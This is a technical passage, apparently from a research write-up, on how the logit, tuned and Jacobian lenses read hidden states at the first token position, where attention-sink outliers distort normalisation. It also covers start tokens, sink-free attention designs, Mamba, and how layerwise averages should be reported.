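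A suitable experiment would use models that can process text without a start token and would start each input at many different places in documents. For each target token, researchers could vary the context from one token to several hundred, as Cífka and Liutkus did. They would then record the top two candidates at every layer, the margin between them, and the KL divergence between neighbouring layers,

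$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\ell+1}\,\|\,p_\ell).$$

Researchers would need to compare positions with similar final distributions. Suppose the top guess changes four times on average at position 1 and twice at position 50. If the difference disappears among cases with similar margins and entropies, uncertainty is enough to explain it. If position 1 still has more changes, something else must contribute, such as an outlier distorting its readings.

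A second test would be to join unrelated passages, as Liu and colleagues did. The first token after the join has little relevant context but is not at position 1. If the top guess changed more often between layers there, that would show that uncertainty can cause extra changes without the first position's unusual hidden state. But the model could still attend to the old passage and might predict a continuation of it, so researchers would need to compare the result with a run on the new passage alone.

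## What do the logit lens and the tuned lens report at the first position?

The logit lens and the tuned lens both finish by applying the model's final normalisation and unembedding. In most current models, the hidden state at the first position contains an outlier, which causes normalisation to shrink everything else in the state. The resulting readings follow a pattern that short context alone would not produce.

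### One large coordinate shrinks the others

Suppose an ordinary hidden state has a norm, or length, of 100. The state at the first position has the same ordinary part plus one more coordinate, number $k$, with a value of 3,000. Its norm is

$$\sqrt{100^2+3000^2}\approx 3002 .$$

Normalisation brings both states to the same length, so the ordinary part ends up about 30 times smaller at the first position than elsewhere.

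The outlier also weakens the effect of later layers. Suppose a layer adds an update of norm 20, perpendicular to the hidden state. The update turns the ordinary state by 11 degrees and the first-position state by 0.4 degrees. Normalisation discards length, so only this change of direction can affect the guess. Even if 25 layers in a row added such an update in the same direction, the first-position state would turn by only 9.5 degrees, less than the ordinary state turns after one update.

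To see what this does to the guess, let $n$ be the normalised state before the learned scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$, and let $w_v$ be the unembedding's row for token $v$. The token's logit has three parts:

$$z_v=\underbrace{\gamma_k n_k w_{vk}}_{\text{outlier}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i\ne k}\gamma_i n_i w_{vi}}_{\text{ordinary part}}+\underbrace{\beta\cdot w_v}_{\text{offset}} .$$

The offset is the same for every input, and models with RMSnorm, such as Llama, don't have one.

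In a model with 4,096 coordinates, normalisation gives every state a length of 64. At the first position, the outlier accounts for nearly all of that length. Suppose that without the outlier, the first token "Miles" would put "Davis" 6 logits ahead of a comma, and that normalising with the outlier present shrinks this lead to 0.2. If the comma's unembedding weight for coordinate $k$ is 0.05 higher than that of "Davis", the outlier also adds 3.2 logits in the comma's favour, so the comma leads by 3.0. If a different first token favoured the comma by 6 logits without the outlier, the comma would lead by 3.4 with it. The outlier therefore reduces the difference between the two first tokens from 12 logits to 0.4.

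### The same guess for almost any first token

The outlier has nearly the same size and appears in the same coordinates whatever the text, so the logit lens should give nearly the same prediction for any first token throughout the middle layers. In Llama 2 7B, layer 2 writes the outlier and layer 31 removes it, so the prediction should hardly change over 29 of the model's 32 layers.

Guesses at the first position can therefore stay the same for most of the network and still contain almost no information about the first token or what follows it. The usual measures of instability would give conflicting results for such a column. The top guess rarely changes, which suggests stability, but the prediction depth is at least 31 unless the fixed guess matches the final one. The KL divergence from the final output would stay roughly level and then shift suddenly near the end.

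This assumes that the outlier favours some tokens over others. If $\gamma_k$ were close to zero, or all tokens had nearly the same unembedding weight for coordinate $k$, the outlier would shrink the ordinary part without favouring any token. In a model with RMSnorm, the tokens would keep the order that the ordinary part gives them, but a probability ratio of 400 to 1 would fall to about 1.2 to 1. The distribution would be almost uniform, and the top guess could change between layers as often as at any other position, because the updates would be just as large relative to the ordinary part.

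In a model with an offset, such as GPT-2, the offset could then determine the guess. The blog post *J-Lens* reports a correlation of 0.66 between the logits that GPT-2's offset adds and the log frequencies of tokens in a sample of 300,000, so a guess dominated by the offset would tend to be a common token.

### An abrupt change near the end

When a late layer subtracts all 3,000 at once, the state turns by 88 degrees and the ordinary part returns to its full size. In some models, several layers each subtract part of the outlier. The table shows how the example changes as the outlier shrinks.

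| Outlier remaining | Norm of the state | Ordinary part is smaller by | An update of norm 20 turns the state by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3,002 | 30 times | 0.4° |
| 1,500 | 1,503 | 15 times | 0.8° |
| 300 | 316 | 3.2 times | 3.6° |
| 100 | 141 | 1.4 times | 8.0° |
| 0 | 100 | – | 11.3° |

Removing half of the outlier barely changes the lens's prediction. Even with 90 per cent of the outlier gone, the ordinary part is only about a third of its normal size. The prediction should therefore change mainly at the last layer that removes part of the outlier, even when the removal starts earlier.

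The final output can still depend on the first token because a value of 3,000 in one coordinate does not overwrite the others. Once the outlier is gone, the final normalisation brings the other coordinates back to full size, and the unembedding can use them.

Predicting the second token from the first requires only the frequencies of token pairs. The earliest layers could look these up before the outlier forms, or the last layers could do so after removing it. A fixed guess in the middle layers is therefore not evidence that the model has lost information about the first token.

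One could check by copying a middle-layer state, setting the copy's outlier coordinates to ordinary values and applying the lens to it. This would leave the model's own computation unchanged, unlike the experiments that zeroed the outlier while the model was running. If different first tokens then gave sensibly different guesses, the original state must have contained the information. Nonsensical guesses would be harder to interpret, because the logit lens can fail on ordinary states too.

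### Do published results show this pattern?

A single grid of predictions can't show whether the middle-layer prediction is the same for different first tokens, because it contains only one first token. A proper test would compare the first columns of several texts that begin with different words. The best-known logit lens grids leave out the first position, and the tuned lens grid that Belrose and colleagues made for the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* covers only that text.

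Measurements of hidden states provide better evidence. *How Attention Sinks Emerge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the state at the first position as deterministic, with a large norm and a fixed direction. Shi and colleagues' measurements in Qwen3 4B agree with this description. The logit lens applies the same function to every state and discards the state's length, so states that point in nearly the same direction must give nearly the same logits. The top guesses could still differ if the leading candidates were almost tied.

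*J-Lens* reports a similar effect on actual guesses, although not at the first position. The experiment placed a fitted matrix in front of the logit lens in GPT-2 small and kept only the largest 1 per cent of the matrix's weights, which belonged to two of the model's known outlier coordinates. Across 60 test prompts, only nine different tokens ever ranked first, and the top five were generic filler such as commas and spaces. When a few coordinates control the logits, different inputs can produce the same guesses.

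Those filler guesses also scored well. The reduced matrix ranked the model's own top prediction higher than the logit lens did at 7 of 11 layers, whereas the full matrix had ranked it lower at all 11. Common tokens are often the model's top prediction, so a lens that always ranks them highly scores well without extracting anything from the hidden state. A fixed reading at the first position could look accurate for the same reason.

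Descriptions of how guesses usually develop across layers may not apply to the first position. Wang (2025) extends the logit lens to Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 in the *LogitLens4LLMs* toolkit, which uses the same formula at every position. In an example from Llama 2 7B, Wang describes layers 5 to 15 as establishing the semantic context and layers 20 to 30 as settling the exact word. At the first position, the outlier appears before these layers and remains until layer 31 removes it, so we should not expect the same progression there.

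### The logit lens also fails elsewhere

Some poor readings at the first position are unrelated to the outlier. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens systematically gives some tokens too much probability and others too little. They measured this *bias* as the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final distribution, both averaged over a dataset, so errors that cancel out over many positions do not count towards it.

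In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A bias of 4 bits means the lens gives tokens 16 times too little probability, on a geometric average weighted by the model's own predictions. By comparison, the bias of Pythia 160M's final predictions relative to Pythia 12B's was only 0.0068 bits.

The first position can't account for a bias of this size. In a sequence of 2,048 tokens, an error of 10 bits at position 1 and none elsewhere would contribute at most 0.005 bits to the bias. The outlier's effects therefore add to a fault present throughout the text.

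Belrose and colleagues argue that this bias makes it misleading to interpret the sequence of predictions as a model updating its beliefs. A rational agent's beliefs should not shift in a predictable direction, but someone who knew the lens's bias could bet against its predictions and expect to win. At the first position, an observer might even know the middle-layer prediction before seeing the text.

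The second general fault is that the logit lens can return the input token instead of a prediction of the next one. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, from two other open model families, the input token was often the top prediction in more than half the layers. A likely reason is that the hidden state still contains the token's embedding. If a model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, that vector tends to give its own token a high logit. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-2 also shares the matrix but its predictions mostly move away from the input after the first layer.

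An echo at the first position could be mistaken for a meaningful reading because it depends on the first token. Replacing that token would distinguish an echo from a fixed guess, since only the echo would change. A model could also show both. The outlier shrinks the embedding along with everything else, so the echo should appear mainly before the outlier forms or after it is removed.

An earlier repair for GPT-Neo keeps the model's last layer and applies it to the intermediate state before decoding:

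$$\mathrm{LogitLens}^{\mathrm{ext}}(h_\ell)=W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h_\ell+F_L(h_\ell)\big),$$

where $F_L$ is the last layer's update. Belrose and colleagues report that this was only partly successful. At the first position, its effect should depend on which layer removes the outlier. In Llama 3 8B, the last layer's MLP does so, and keeping that layer might reveal the ordinary part. In Llama 2 7B, the removal happens one layer earlier, so keeping only the last layer would probably leave the outlier in place.

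### Why the tuned lens need not repair the first position

The logit lens leaves out later updates, which at the first position include the −3,000 update that cancels the outlier. The first correction Belrose and colleagues propose replaces the missing updates with a learned constant, $b_\ell$, which is the same at every position. If the outlier occurs only at position 1 of each 2,048-token chunk, the average missing update in that coordinate is −3,000/2,048, or about −1.5. Adding this constant would leave almost all of the outlier in place.

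The full tuned lens also has a matrix, $A_\ell$, and could do better. It applies this matrix before normalisation, so setting the column for coordinate $k$ to zero would remove the outlier before it could shrink the other coordinates. Other positions would lose little if coordinate $k$ is unimportant there. A tuned lens can therefore correct for the outlier at the first position in principle, but whether it does depends on the training objective.

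The tuned lens's training put little weight on the first position. The training text was split into 2,048-token chunks, so position 1 supplied about 0.05 per cent of the data. Each step used about 262,000 tokens, including 128 first positions, for a total of 32,000 first-position examples over 250 steps. By comparison, the matrix for one layer of the largest GPT-2 has 2.56 million entries. Correcting a 10-bit error at position 1 would lower the average training loss by just 0.005 bits.

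The same averaging makes a failure at the first position hard to notice. Belrose and colleagues evaluated their lenses on 16.4 million tokens. If they used chunks of the same length, about 8,000 of these tokens were at the first position. A 10-bit error at each of them would raise perplexity by only about 0.3 per cent. We therefore can't infer how well the tuned lens works at the first position from its lower bias and perplexity across whole sequences.

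However, position 1 can influence one part of the matrix more than the 0.05 per cent figure suggests. Column $k$ multiplies a value of 3,000 at position 1 and much smaller values at other positions, so a small change to that column can have a large effect on the first position's reading. Training could make the column map this outlier to a vector that decodes to the average final prediction over all first tokens. This would lower the KL divergence and produce a plausible guess, but the guess would be nearly the same after "Hong" as after "the".

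The tuned lens can also produce plausible guesses without using the hidden state. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared several lenses on Anthropic's models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the constant $b_\ell$. When they removed the constant, the two lenses gave almost the same distributions. They conclude that the tuned lens is "ignoring the input" in those layers.

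If a model has an outlier in such layers, even this constant may not help at the first position. Suppose the constant has a norm of 100 and is perpendicular to the hidden state. Adding it would turn an ordinary state by 45 degrees but the first-position state by only 1.9 degrees. The tuned lens would give nearly the same prediction as the logit lens at position 1, while improving on it at every other position.

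Removing the outlier might not be enough either. The lens learns each map mostly from positions where later layers can still bring in information from other tokens. They can't do this at position 1, so a map that predicts the outcome well at position 500 may still be wrong there.

Measuring the tuned lens's KL divergence separately at position 1 and comparing its predictions for different first tokens can distinguish these possibilities. Low divergence alone doesn't establish a repair, because a lens that makes the same prediction for every first token could also achieve it when the model's final predictions are similar. The lens's predictions should also vary with the first token as the model's final predictions do.

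### Do Pythia's outlier dimensions come from the first position?

Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces two outlier dimensions that dominate the hidden states' covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together. When they removed these dimensions, the covariance changed smoothly from layer to layer. They suggest that outliers like these may make the logit lens look worse, because their presence or absence changes the input to its normalisation.

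The covariance combines all positions, so it doesn't reveal where the outliers are. But a single position per chunk would be enough to produce the effect. If a coordinate is 3,000 at position 1 and near zero at the other 2,047 positions, its variance is about

$$\frac{3000^2}{2048}\approx 4400 .$$

An ordinary state with norm 100 and 4,096 coordinates has an average variance of at most about 2.4 per coordinate. The outlier's variance would be about 1,800 times as large, even though the outlier occurs at only 0.05 per cent of positions.

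A dimension with the same large value at every position would have no variance, so it could not dominate the covariance. The values in Pythia's two dimensions must therefore vary between tokens. An outlier at the first position would cause this variation, but so would outliers at full stops or line breaks.

Another result suggests that these dimensions affect the lens more widely. When Belrose and colleagues applied tuned lenses to layers they were not trained on, the loss rose more when a lens went from a layer with the outlier dimensions to one without them than when it went the other way. Poor readings at position 1 could hardly produce a visible difference in average loss by themselves, because the loss there would have to rise by 205 nats to raise the average by 0.1. Either the outliers also occur at other positions, or they change the fitted map and so harm readings elsewhere. Recomputing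 the covariance without position 1 would show which positions the outliers come from.

### How newer lenses treat initial positions

The *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, has a different purpose from the tuned lens. It is meant to find concepts that the model is disposed to put into words, either now or later in the text. For each layer, they measure how small changes to a hidden state at position $t$ affect the final hidden states at that position and all later ones. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes these effects. They average it over positions and texts:

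$$J_\ell=\mathbb E_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}\right],\qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The average covers 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, so position 1 is one of 128 starting positions, a larger share than in the tuned lens's training data. Early positions can also affect more later positions, so the first 16 account for 23 per cent of all pairs of $t$ and $t'$, though they are only 12.5 per cent of starting positions.

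To reduce artefacts, Gurnee and colleagues considered leaving out the first several positions, as well as positions whose hidden states had unusually large norms. In their tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, excluding the first several tokens did not meaningfully improve on the default lens. These tests measured how well the lens recovered intermediate concepts and how strongly the directions it found affected the model's output, but did not measure the quality of readings at position 1.

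The number of skipped positions made a large difference in a much smaller test. *J-Lens*, a project by a self-described beginner who used AI to write the code, fitted the Jacobian lens to GPT-2 small and checked how highly the lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction. With no positions skipped, the median rank in early layers averaged 8,320. Skipping the first 16 positions improved this to 1,937, and skipping 32 to 408. The logit lens still did far better, with ranks from 1 to 43.

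The outlier at position 1 can't explain all of this improvement, because the second and third versions both excluded it. Skipping early positions also leaves starting positions with fewer later tokens to affect, so the average gives more weight to the current prediction, which is what this test measured. That might explain some of the further gain, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

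The test doesn't directly contradict the result for Sonnet 4.5 either. Gurnee and colleagues report that the Jacobian lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token through most of the network, which they attribute to its purpose. The GPT-2 test first used only 30 sequences. Using 150 didn't change the ranking of the lenses, but the two studies still differ in model, amount of data and measure.

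Another blog post, *Anthropic's J-Lens*, excluded the first 16 positions as attention sinks when fitting the J-lens to GPT-2 Medium. The J-lens still predicted the next token less well than the logit lens. The post attributes this to a few directions that the fitted matrix amplified about ten times as much as the rest, which favoured punctuation and grammatical tokens. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix improved the J-lens at every layer, and at layer 12 its score rose to 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens. Excluding the initial positions was therefore not enough to fix the J-lens, although this result comes from one small model and, in places, only 32 samples.

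Among published lenses, *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* skips the first 16 positions, and *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* skips the first 4. The Olmo lenses also leave out the last position, which has no later tokens to affect and would make the average closer to the identity matrix. Their author made four fitting mistakes that all gave plausible results, and found them only by comparing the matrices with a published lens.

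Skipping these positions during fitting doesn't make the lens reliable there. If the hidden state at position 1 consists of an outlier of 3,000 in coordinate $k$ and an ordinary part $s$, the lens computes

$$J_\ell h_\ell(1)=3000\,J_\ell e_k+J_\ell s ,$$

where $e_k$ has a 1 in coordinate $k$ and zeros elsewhere. Unless $J_\ell$ nearly removes that coordinate, the first term dominates and the reading is again almost the same for every first token. The published Qwen3 8B lens covers layers 9 to 27, all of which lie between layer 7, where the outlier appears, and layer 35, where its removal begins. Someone who applies this lens to position 1 is using it on a kind of hidden state that its fitting excluded.

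The affected positions may also differ between lenses fitted at different stages of training. *How Attention Sinks Emerge in Large Language Models* follows a 30-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. Its attention sink first appeared in deep layers, then spread temporarily over several early positions in shallow layers, and finally settled at position 1 with a circuit in the first two layers. If Olmo developed similarly, lenses from its early checkpoints could have a shorter run of fixed guesses at position 1, or unusual readings at the next few positions as well.

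## What changes when the start token or the attention sink is removed?

On ordinary text, lack of context, attention to a single token and the outlier usually occur together at the first position. Researchers can change the input or the architecture so that only some of them are present, to find out how much each contributes to poor readings.

### One word in three settings

Suppose "Miles" is a single token, and a model predicts the token after it in three inputs. "Miles" stands alone at position 1 in the first, follows a start token in the second, and follows a start token and fifty tokens of a recipe in the third. Each cause leads to different expectations about how the three predictions will compare.

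| Cause | Alone | After a start token | After a start token and a recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little information | Broad final output, with close candidates swapping places between layers | Almost the same | Almost the same, unless the recipe misleads the model |
| Attention only to itself | Every head returns the word's own value vector | Heads can attend to the start token instead | Heads can also attend to the recipe |
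| Outlier | Nearly fixed guesses in the middle layers and an abrupt change near the end | Guesses depend on the word at every layer | Guesses depend on the word at every layer |

If lack of information were the only cause, the final output would be about equally uncertain for all three inputs. If the outlier were the main cause, adding the start token would change the intermediate predictions a lot and the final output much less. The start token might still improve the final output somewhat, because more layers could then process "Miles" at its usual scale.

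Adding a start token gives "Miles" another token to attend to and moves the outlier, so the effects of these two changes can't be separated. Masking attention in the recipe input so that "Miles" could attend only to itself would not separate them either. Li and colleagues found that this kind of mask creates a new sink in Llama 2 7B. Separating the effects requires a model in which a token can attend only to itself without becoming an outlier.

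### What a start token does for the first word

With a start token in place, a head that has nothing useful to fetch no longer has to return the word's own value vector. Suppose the value vector of "Miles" has length 3 and that of the start token has length 0.3. When "Miles" stands alone, the head's output has length 3. If the head instead puts 90 per cent of its attention on the start token, the output has a length of at most

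$$0.9\times0.3+0.1\times3=0.57 .$$

In models that keep their outlier on the start token, the hidden state of "Miles" also stays ordinary, so normalisation doesn't shrink the information about the word.

The start token gives the model almost no information about the next word. If it precedes every training sequence, including those that begin in the middle of a document, it is constant and so carries no information. If developers place it only before complete documents, it marks the beginning of a document, which might help the model predict what follows a word that often opens a title. Either way, when the first word is "Miles", the model has no context to indicate whether the text is about Miles Davis or a distance.

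Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the attention sink in GPT-2 to the first position's vector. A start token helps the first word in this model by moving it to position 2.

### Removing the start token after training

Whether a model can work without its start token depends on how its developers prepared the training data. Barbero and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens. They joined documents end to end, put an end token after each one, and cut the result into chunks of 2,048 tokens. In some models, a token could attend to all earlier tokens in its chunk, including those from other documents, while others used *intra-document masking* to restrict attention to the token's own document.

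Barbero and colleagues also varied the start token. Some models had none, one had a start token before each document, and others had one fixed at position 1 of every chunk. Every later token in the chunk could attend to a fixed start token, even under intra-document masking. They then tested the models on 100 sequences of 512 to 2,048 tokens. The table gives the *sink share*, the share of heads that on average put more than 30 per cent of their attention on the first position.

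| Attention in training | Start token in training | Test input | Sink share | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chunk | None | Text | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Whole chunk | None | End token, then text | 65.10% | 2.69 |
| Whole chunk | Fixed at position 1 | Start token, then text | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Whole chunk | Fixed at position 1 | Text | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Own document | None | Text | 28.23% | 2.67 |
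| Own document | Before each document | Start token, then text | 83.33% | 2.67 |
| Own document | Before each document | Text | 50.24% | 2.68 |
| Own document | Fixed at position 1 | Start token, then text | 90.56% | 2.67 |
| Own document | Fixed at position 1 | Text | 0.00% | 7.78 |

When the start token was removed, the models that had a fixed one lost their attention sink, and their predictions became much worse. A loss of 7.56 nats corresponds to choosing among about 1,900 equally likely tokens, compared with 15 at a loss of 2.69. As with the zeroed massive activations in Llama 2 13B, most of the increase in loss must come from later positions, which no longer had the sink they relied on.

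In these models, an ordinary word at position 1 does not become a sink, even though it still attends only to itself. The model also needs MLPs that turn this attention pattern into a sink, and training does not push the model to develop them if every training sequence begins with the same start token.

Models trained without a start token form a sink on whatever token comes first, but it can be much weaker. Barbero and colleagues measured sink shares of 65 and 28 per cent in such models, against 91 per cent with a start token, although they describe the sink as slightly weaker. The difference may partly reflect training time. In models with about 1 billion parameters, Peng and colleagues found a sink share of 36 per cent with a start token and 10 per cent without one after 20 billion training tokens. After 100 billion, the shares were 77 and 80 per cent respectively.

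Training data can also move the sink to another position. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports experiments with models of about 60 million parameters. When the same token was fixed at position 1, 2 or 3 of every training sequence, the sink formed on that token, with sink shares of 74, 69 and 70 per cent respectively. Replacing the first token of each training sequence with a random one left the sink at position 1 and raised its share from 18 to 27 per cent. When the first two tokens were random, the sink mostly moved to position 2.

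These results are a reason not to use a model trained with a fixed start token for the three-setting comparison. Removing the token would disrupt the whole model, so we would learn little about the first position in general from its readings for "Miles" alone. Barbero and colleagues' model with a start token before each document is a better candidate, because its loss is almost the same with or without that token.

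### Why Llama keeps its sink and Mistral does not

The collapse in these small models seems to contradict Peng and colleagues' finding that removing the start token from Llama models changes attention only in the earliest layers. They published sink shares averaged over all layers and over all but the first few. From these averages we can estimate the shares in individual layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

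| Layers | With start token | Without start token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0% |
| 2 | 99% | 0% |
| 3 to 32 | 95% | 95% |

Without a start token, the sink disappears from two layers and remains intact in the other 30. This fits the earlier explanation that Llama needs two layers to turn the first position's unusual attention output into a fixed state. A start token has a recognisable embedding from the outset, so attention heads can use it as a sink sooner.

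Peng and colleagues argue that averaging over layers, as Barbero and colleagues did, can hide this pattern. That is a fair criticism of results such as a fall from 94 to 89 per cent, but averaging can't explain a sink share of 0.05 per cent. In a 12-layer model, a single layer with sinks in all its heads would bring the average to 8 per cent. The small models with a fixed start token therefore lost their sink in every layer.

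The two results are compatible if Llama's training sequences did not all begin with a start token. Barbero and colleagues cite the Llama 3 report for intra-document masking, which developers need only when a sequence contains several documents. If Llama's developers also cut documents at chunk boundaries, many sequences would have begun with an ordinary token, and the model would have had to learn to form a sink there. Llama would then resemble the small model trained with a start token before each document, which kept a sink share of 50 per cent when that token was removed.

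Peng and colleagues, however, write that Llama was always trained with the start token as the first token. If every sequence did begin with one, the results would conflict, and model size or the amount of training would have to be part of the explanation. Training the same small model with different proportions of sequences that begin with a start token would help settle this.

Llama also predicts slightly worse without the start token. On texts of up to 64 tokens, scored on the same words in both conditions, the loss of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 2.66 to 2.79. Some later predictions must also have become worse, because the prediction after the first word could account for the whole increase only if its own loss rose by about 8 nats, which is implausibly large.

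Mistral 7B v0.3 behaves differently. Removing the start token cut its sink share from 87 to 2 per cent and slightly improved its loss, from 2.44 to 2.39. Peng and colleagues attribute this to *sliding-window attention*, in which each token can attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens. The start token drops out of range in long sequences, so they think Mistral never learned to create a sink from position alone.

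This explanation is doubtful, because *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* trained small models with sliding windows and still found a sink on the first token when the window was large enough. The tests used no start token. Some other aspect of Mistral's training may be responsible.

Researchers could easily use Mistral to separate the effect of a token attending only to itself from the effect of an outlier in its hidden state. Without a start token, "Miles" at position 1 still attends only to itself, but it is no longer a sink. If its hidden state also lacks an outlier, as *House of Cards* reported for Mistral 7B, then an outlier can't be what weakens its intermediate predictions, though attending only to itself still could be. Researchers would first have to check the hidden state, because other measurements of Mistral did find an outlier on the first token.

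### Models without a sink on the first token

Some architectures remove the pressure to form a sink by allowing a head to reduce its own output. Let $s$ be the first token's attention score with itself and $v_1$ its value vector. The head's output at position 1 depends on the design:

| Attention | Output at position 1 |
|---|---|
| Standard softmax | $v_1$ |
| Softmax with an extra learned key and a zero value | $\dfrac{e^s}{e^s+e^{s'}}\,v_1$ |
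| Sigmoid without normalisation | $\dfrac{1}{1+e^{-s}}\,v_1$ |
| Gated attention | $g(x_1)\,v_1$ |

Here $s'$ is the score of the extra key, and $g(x_1)$ is a gate computed from the hidden state at position 1. If $s'$ exceeds $s$ by 3, the extra key takes 95 per cent of the attention and the output shrinks to 5 per cent of $v_1$. These designs therefore also help when a head has nothing useful to retrieve, but the first position still has no other token to attend to.

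*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* trained versions of its 60-million-parameter model with several such designs and measured the loss, the sink share on the first token of the text, and whether massive activations appeared.

| Design | Sink share | Loss | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 18.18% | 3.73 | On the first token |
| Learned token placed before the text | 0.00% | 3.72 | On the learned token |
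| Extra learned key and value | 0.04% | 3.72 | None |
| Extra learned key, zero value | 0.00% | 3.72 | None |
| Extra learned value only | 17.53% | 3.73 | On the first token |
| Sigmoid, normalised | 30.24% | 3.74 | On the first token |
| Sigmoid, not normalised | 0.44% | 3.70 | None |

A learned token becomes both the sink and the outlier, much as a start token does, but an extra key inside each head can act as the sink without creating an outlier in the hidden states. In a model with 1 billion parameters, sigmoid attention without normalisation also removed the massive activations. The sink share fell from 45 to 2 per cent, and the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

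Sun, Chen and colleagues found that a learned key and value removed the massive activations, while a key and value fixed at zero did not. A learned key with a zero value is also enough to remove them, which suggests that models need only a place for surplus attention, not the sink's small constant update.

Replacing the zero value with a fixed vector of large norm moved the sink back to the first token of the text, as we would expect if heads use the sink to avoid adding anything. Both results favour the surplus-attention account, at least in small models.

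Gated attention gives similar results for the sink. In Peng and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models, a gate reduced the sink share to below 1 per cent after 20 billion training tokens, at each of three learning rates. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was about 2 points higher than in standard models with the same number of parameters. After 100 billion tokens, the sink share was still only 2 per cent, but the accuracy advantage had disappeared.

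The first position can remain unusual even after its large values are removed. Peng and colleagues also tested *force-sink masking*, which reserves 16 of the model's 2,048 coordinates for position 1 and the rest for all other positions. After 20 billion tokens, this raised the sink share to between 71 and 77 per cent, while hidden states stayed much smaller than in the standard model. But a lens applied to a masked state at position 1 could use only those 16 coordinates, so its readings would still be restricted even without a large outlier.

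They also tried leaving the prediction at the start token out of the training loss. They expected this to help the sink form, because the model would no longer have to learn a prediction at the same position. But the sink share fell at two learning rates and rose at the third. A model trained this way never learns to predict the first word from the start token, so its final and intermediate predictions there may not be meaningful.

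### A first-token effect in Mamba

Mamba is a *state-space model*, which passes information along the sequence through a running internal state instead of attention. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, report that it can nevertheless develop a sink-like effect. They rewrite the output of the state-space part at position $t$ as a weighted sum over tokens, $y_t=\sum_{j\le t}A_{tj}x_j$. For $j<t$, the weight in one channel is

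$$A_{tj}=(x_t^\top S\,x_j)\,\Delta(x_j)\,\exp\!\Big(-a\sum_{k=j+1}^{t}\Delta(x_k)\Big).$$

The matrix $S$ and the decay rate $a$ are learned, and $\Delta(x_j)$ is a positive step size computed from token $j$. The exponential shrinks the weights of distant tokens, but the first token can keep a large weight if its own step size is large and later ones are small.

These weights can be negative and need not sum to 1, so the effect can't be explained by a need to place surplus attention somewhere, as it is for softmax. Nguyen and colleagues analyse an idealised model with continuous depth. Under simplifying assumptions, including that the parameters are the same at every depth, they prove that almost all later tokens converge exponentially to the first token's direction or its opposite. A trained model must stop well short of this limit, because fully converged hidden states could not produce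 different predictions for different texts.

Measurements of Falcon-Mamba 7B are consistent with the direction of the prediction. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer and counted those that concentrated more than 30 per cent of their weight on the first token. The share of such channels increased with depth, and the first token dominated in the last layers. Models that combine attention and Mamba layers have strong sinks in their attention layers. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports a sink share of 88 per cent for Jamba v0.1, which has 4 attention layers and 28 Mamba layers.

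The analysis also suggests that the first position's hidden state might converge to a vector with a single non-zero coordinate, as it does under a different set of assumptions. Most first tokens' hidden states did so in Mamba-2 blocks that Nguyen and colleagues had simplified by removing several standard components.

A lens would then read almost only that coordinate, but its prediction could vary between first tokens, because whichever coordinate was largest at the start is the one that survives. In Llama, however, the same coordinates dominate for almost any first token. The Falcon-Mamba measurements concern interactions between tokens, so they don't establish whether the model's hidden states develop this way.

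### Why weak first predictions should remain

These changes don't give the model more text, so the lowest average loss that any causal model can reach at position 1 is still $H_1$, the uncertainty that remains after one token. Removing the sink can reduce only the loss above $H_1$. If $H_1$ were 5.7 nats and a standard model's loss were 5.9, removing the sink could lower the loss by at most 0.2 nats. The prediction would still be far weaker than one made with a hundred tokens of context.

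It is unclear how much removing the sink reduces the loss at position 1, because the losses reported for sink-free models are averages over whole sequences, which can hide even a large change at one position. Comparing the loss at position 1 in models with and without a sink, using the same first words, would show this directly.

Without the outlier, intermediate guesses should improve more than the final output. The middle layers could then give different guesses for different first words. The improvement should be clearest after words with a predictable continuation. After "Hong", "Kong" might become the top guess in an early layer and remain so, while the top guess after "the" would keep changing from layer to layer because the candidates have similar probabilities. If the middle layers still gave the same guesses after almost every first word, the outlier could not be the main reason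 for that pattern.

Cagnetta and colleagues' comparison of architectures suggested that having only one token of context limits every model. Mamba is a less clean case in that comparison because Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that its first token may also play a special role. Infini-gram is a better control because it has no hidden states, so neither a sink nor an outlier can explain its weak predictions from a single token.

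## How should layerwise results at the start of a sequence be reported?

Researchers often average a measurement over all positions to describe a model as a whole. The first position can distort this summary, and how much it does so depends on the statistic and the length of the text.

### Averages depend on text length

Suppose the KL divergence between an intermediate prediction and the final output is 12 bits at position 1 and 2 bits everywhere else, and that hidden states have a norm of 3,000 at position 1 and 100 elsewhere.

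| Tokens in the text | Mean KL divergence | Mean norm | Position 1's share of the total squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.25 bits | 463 | 99% |
| 128 | 2.08 bits | 123 | 88% |
| 2,048 | 2.00 bits | 101 | 31% |

In a text of $T$ tokens, position 1 raises the mean KL divergence by $10/T$ bits, which is negligible in a long text. Position 1's share of the squared norm shrinks much more slowly, and would fall to 10 per cent only in a text of about 8,100 tokens.

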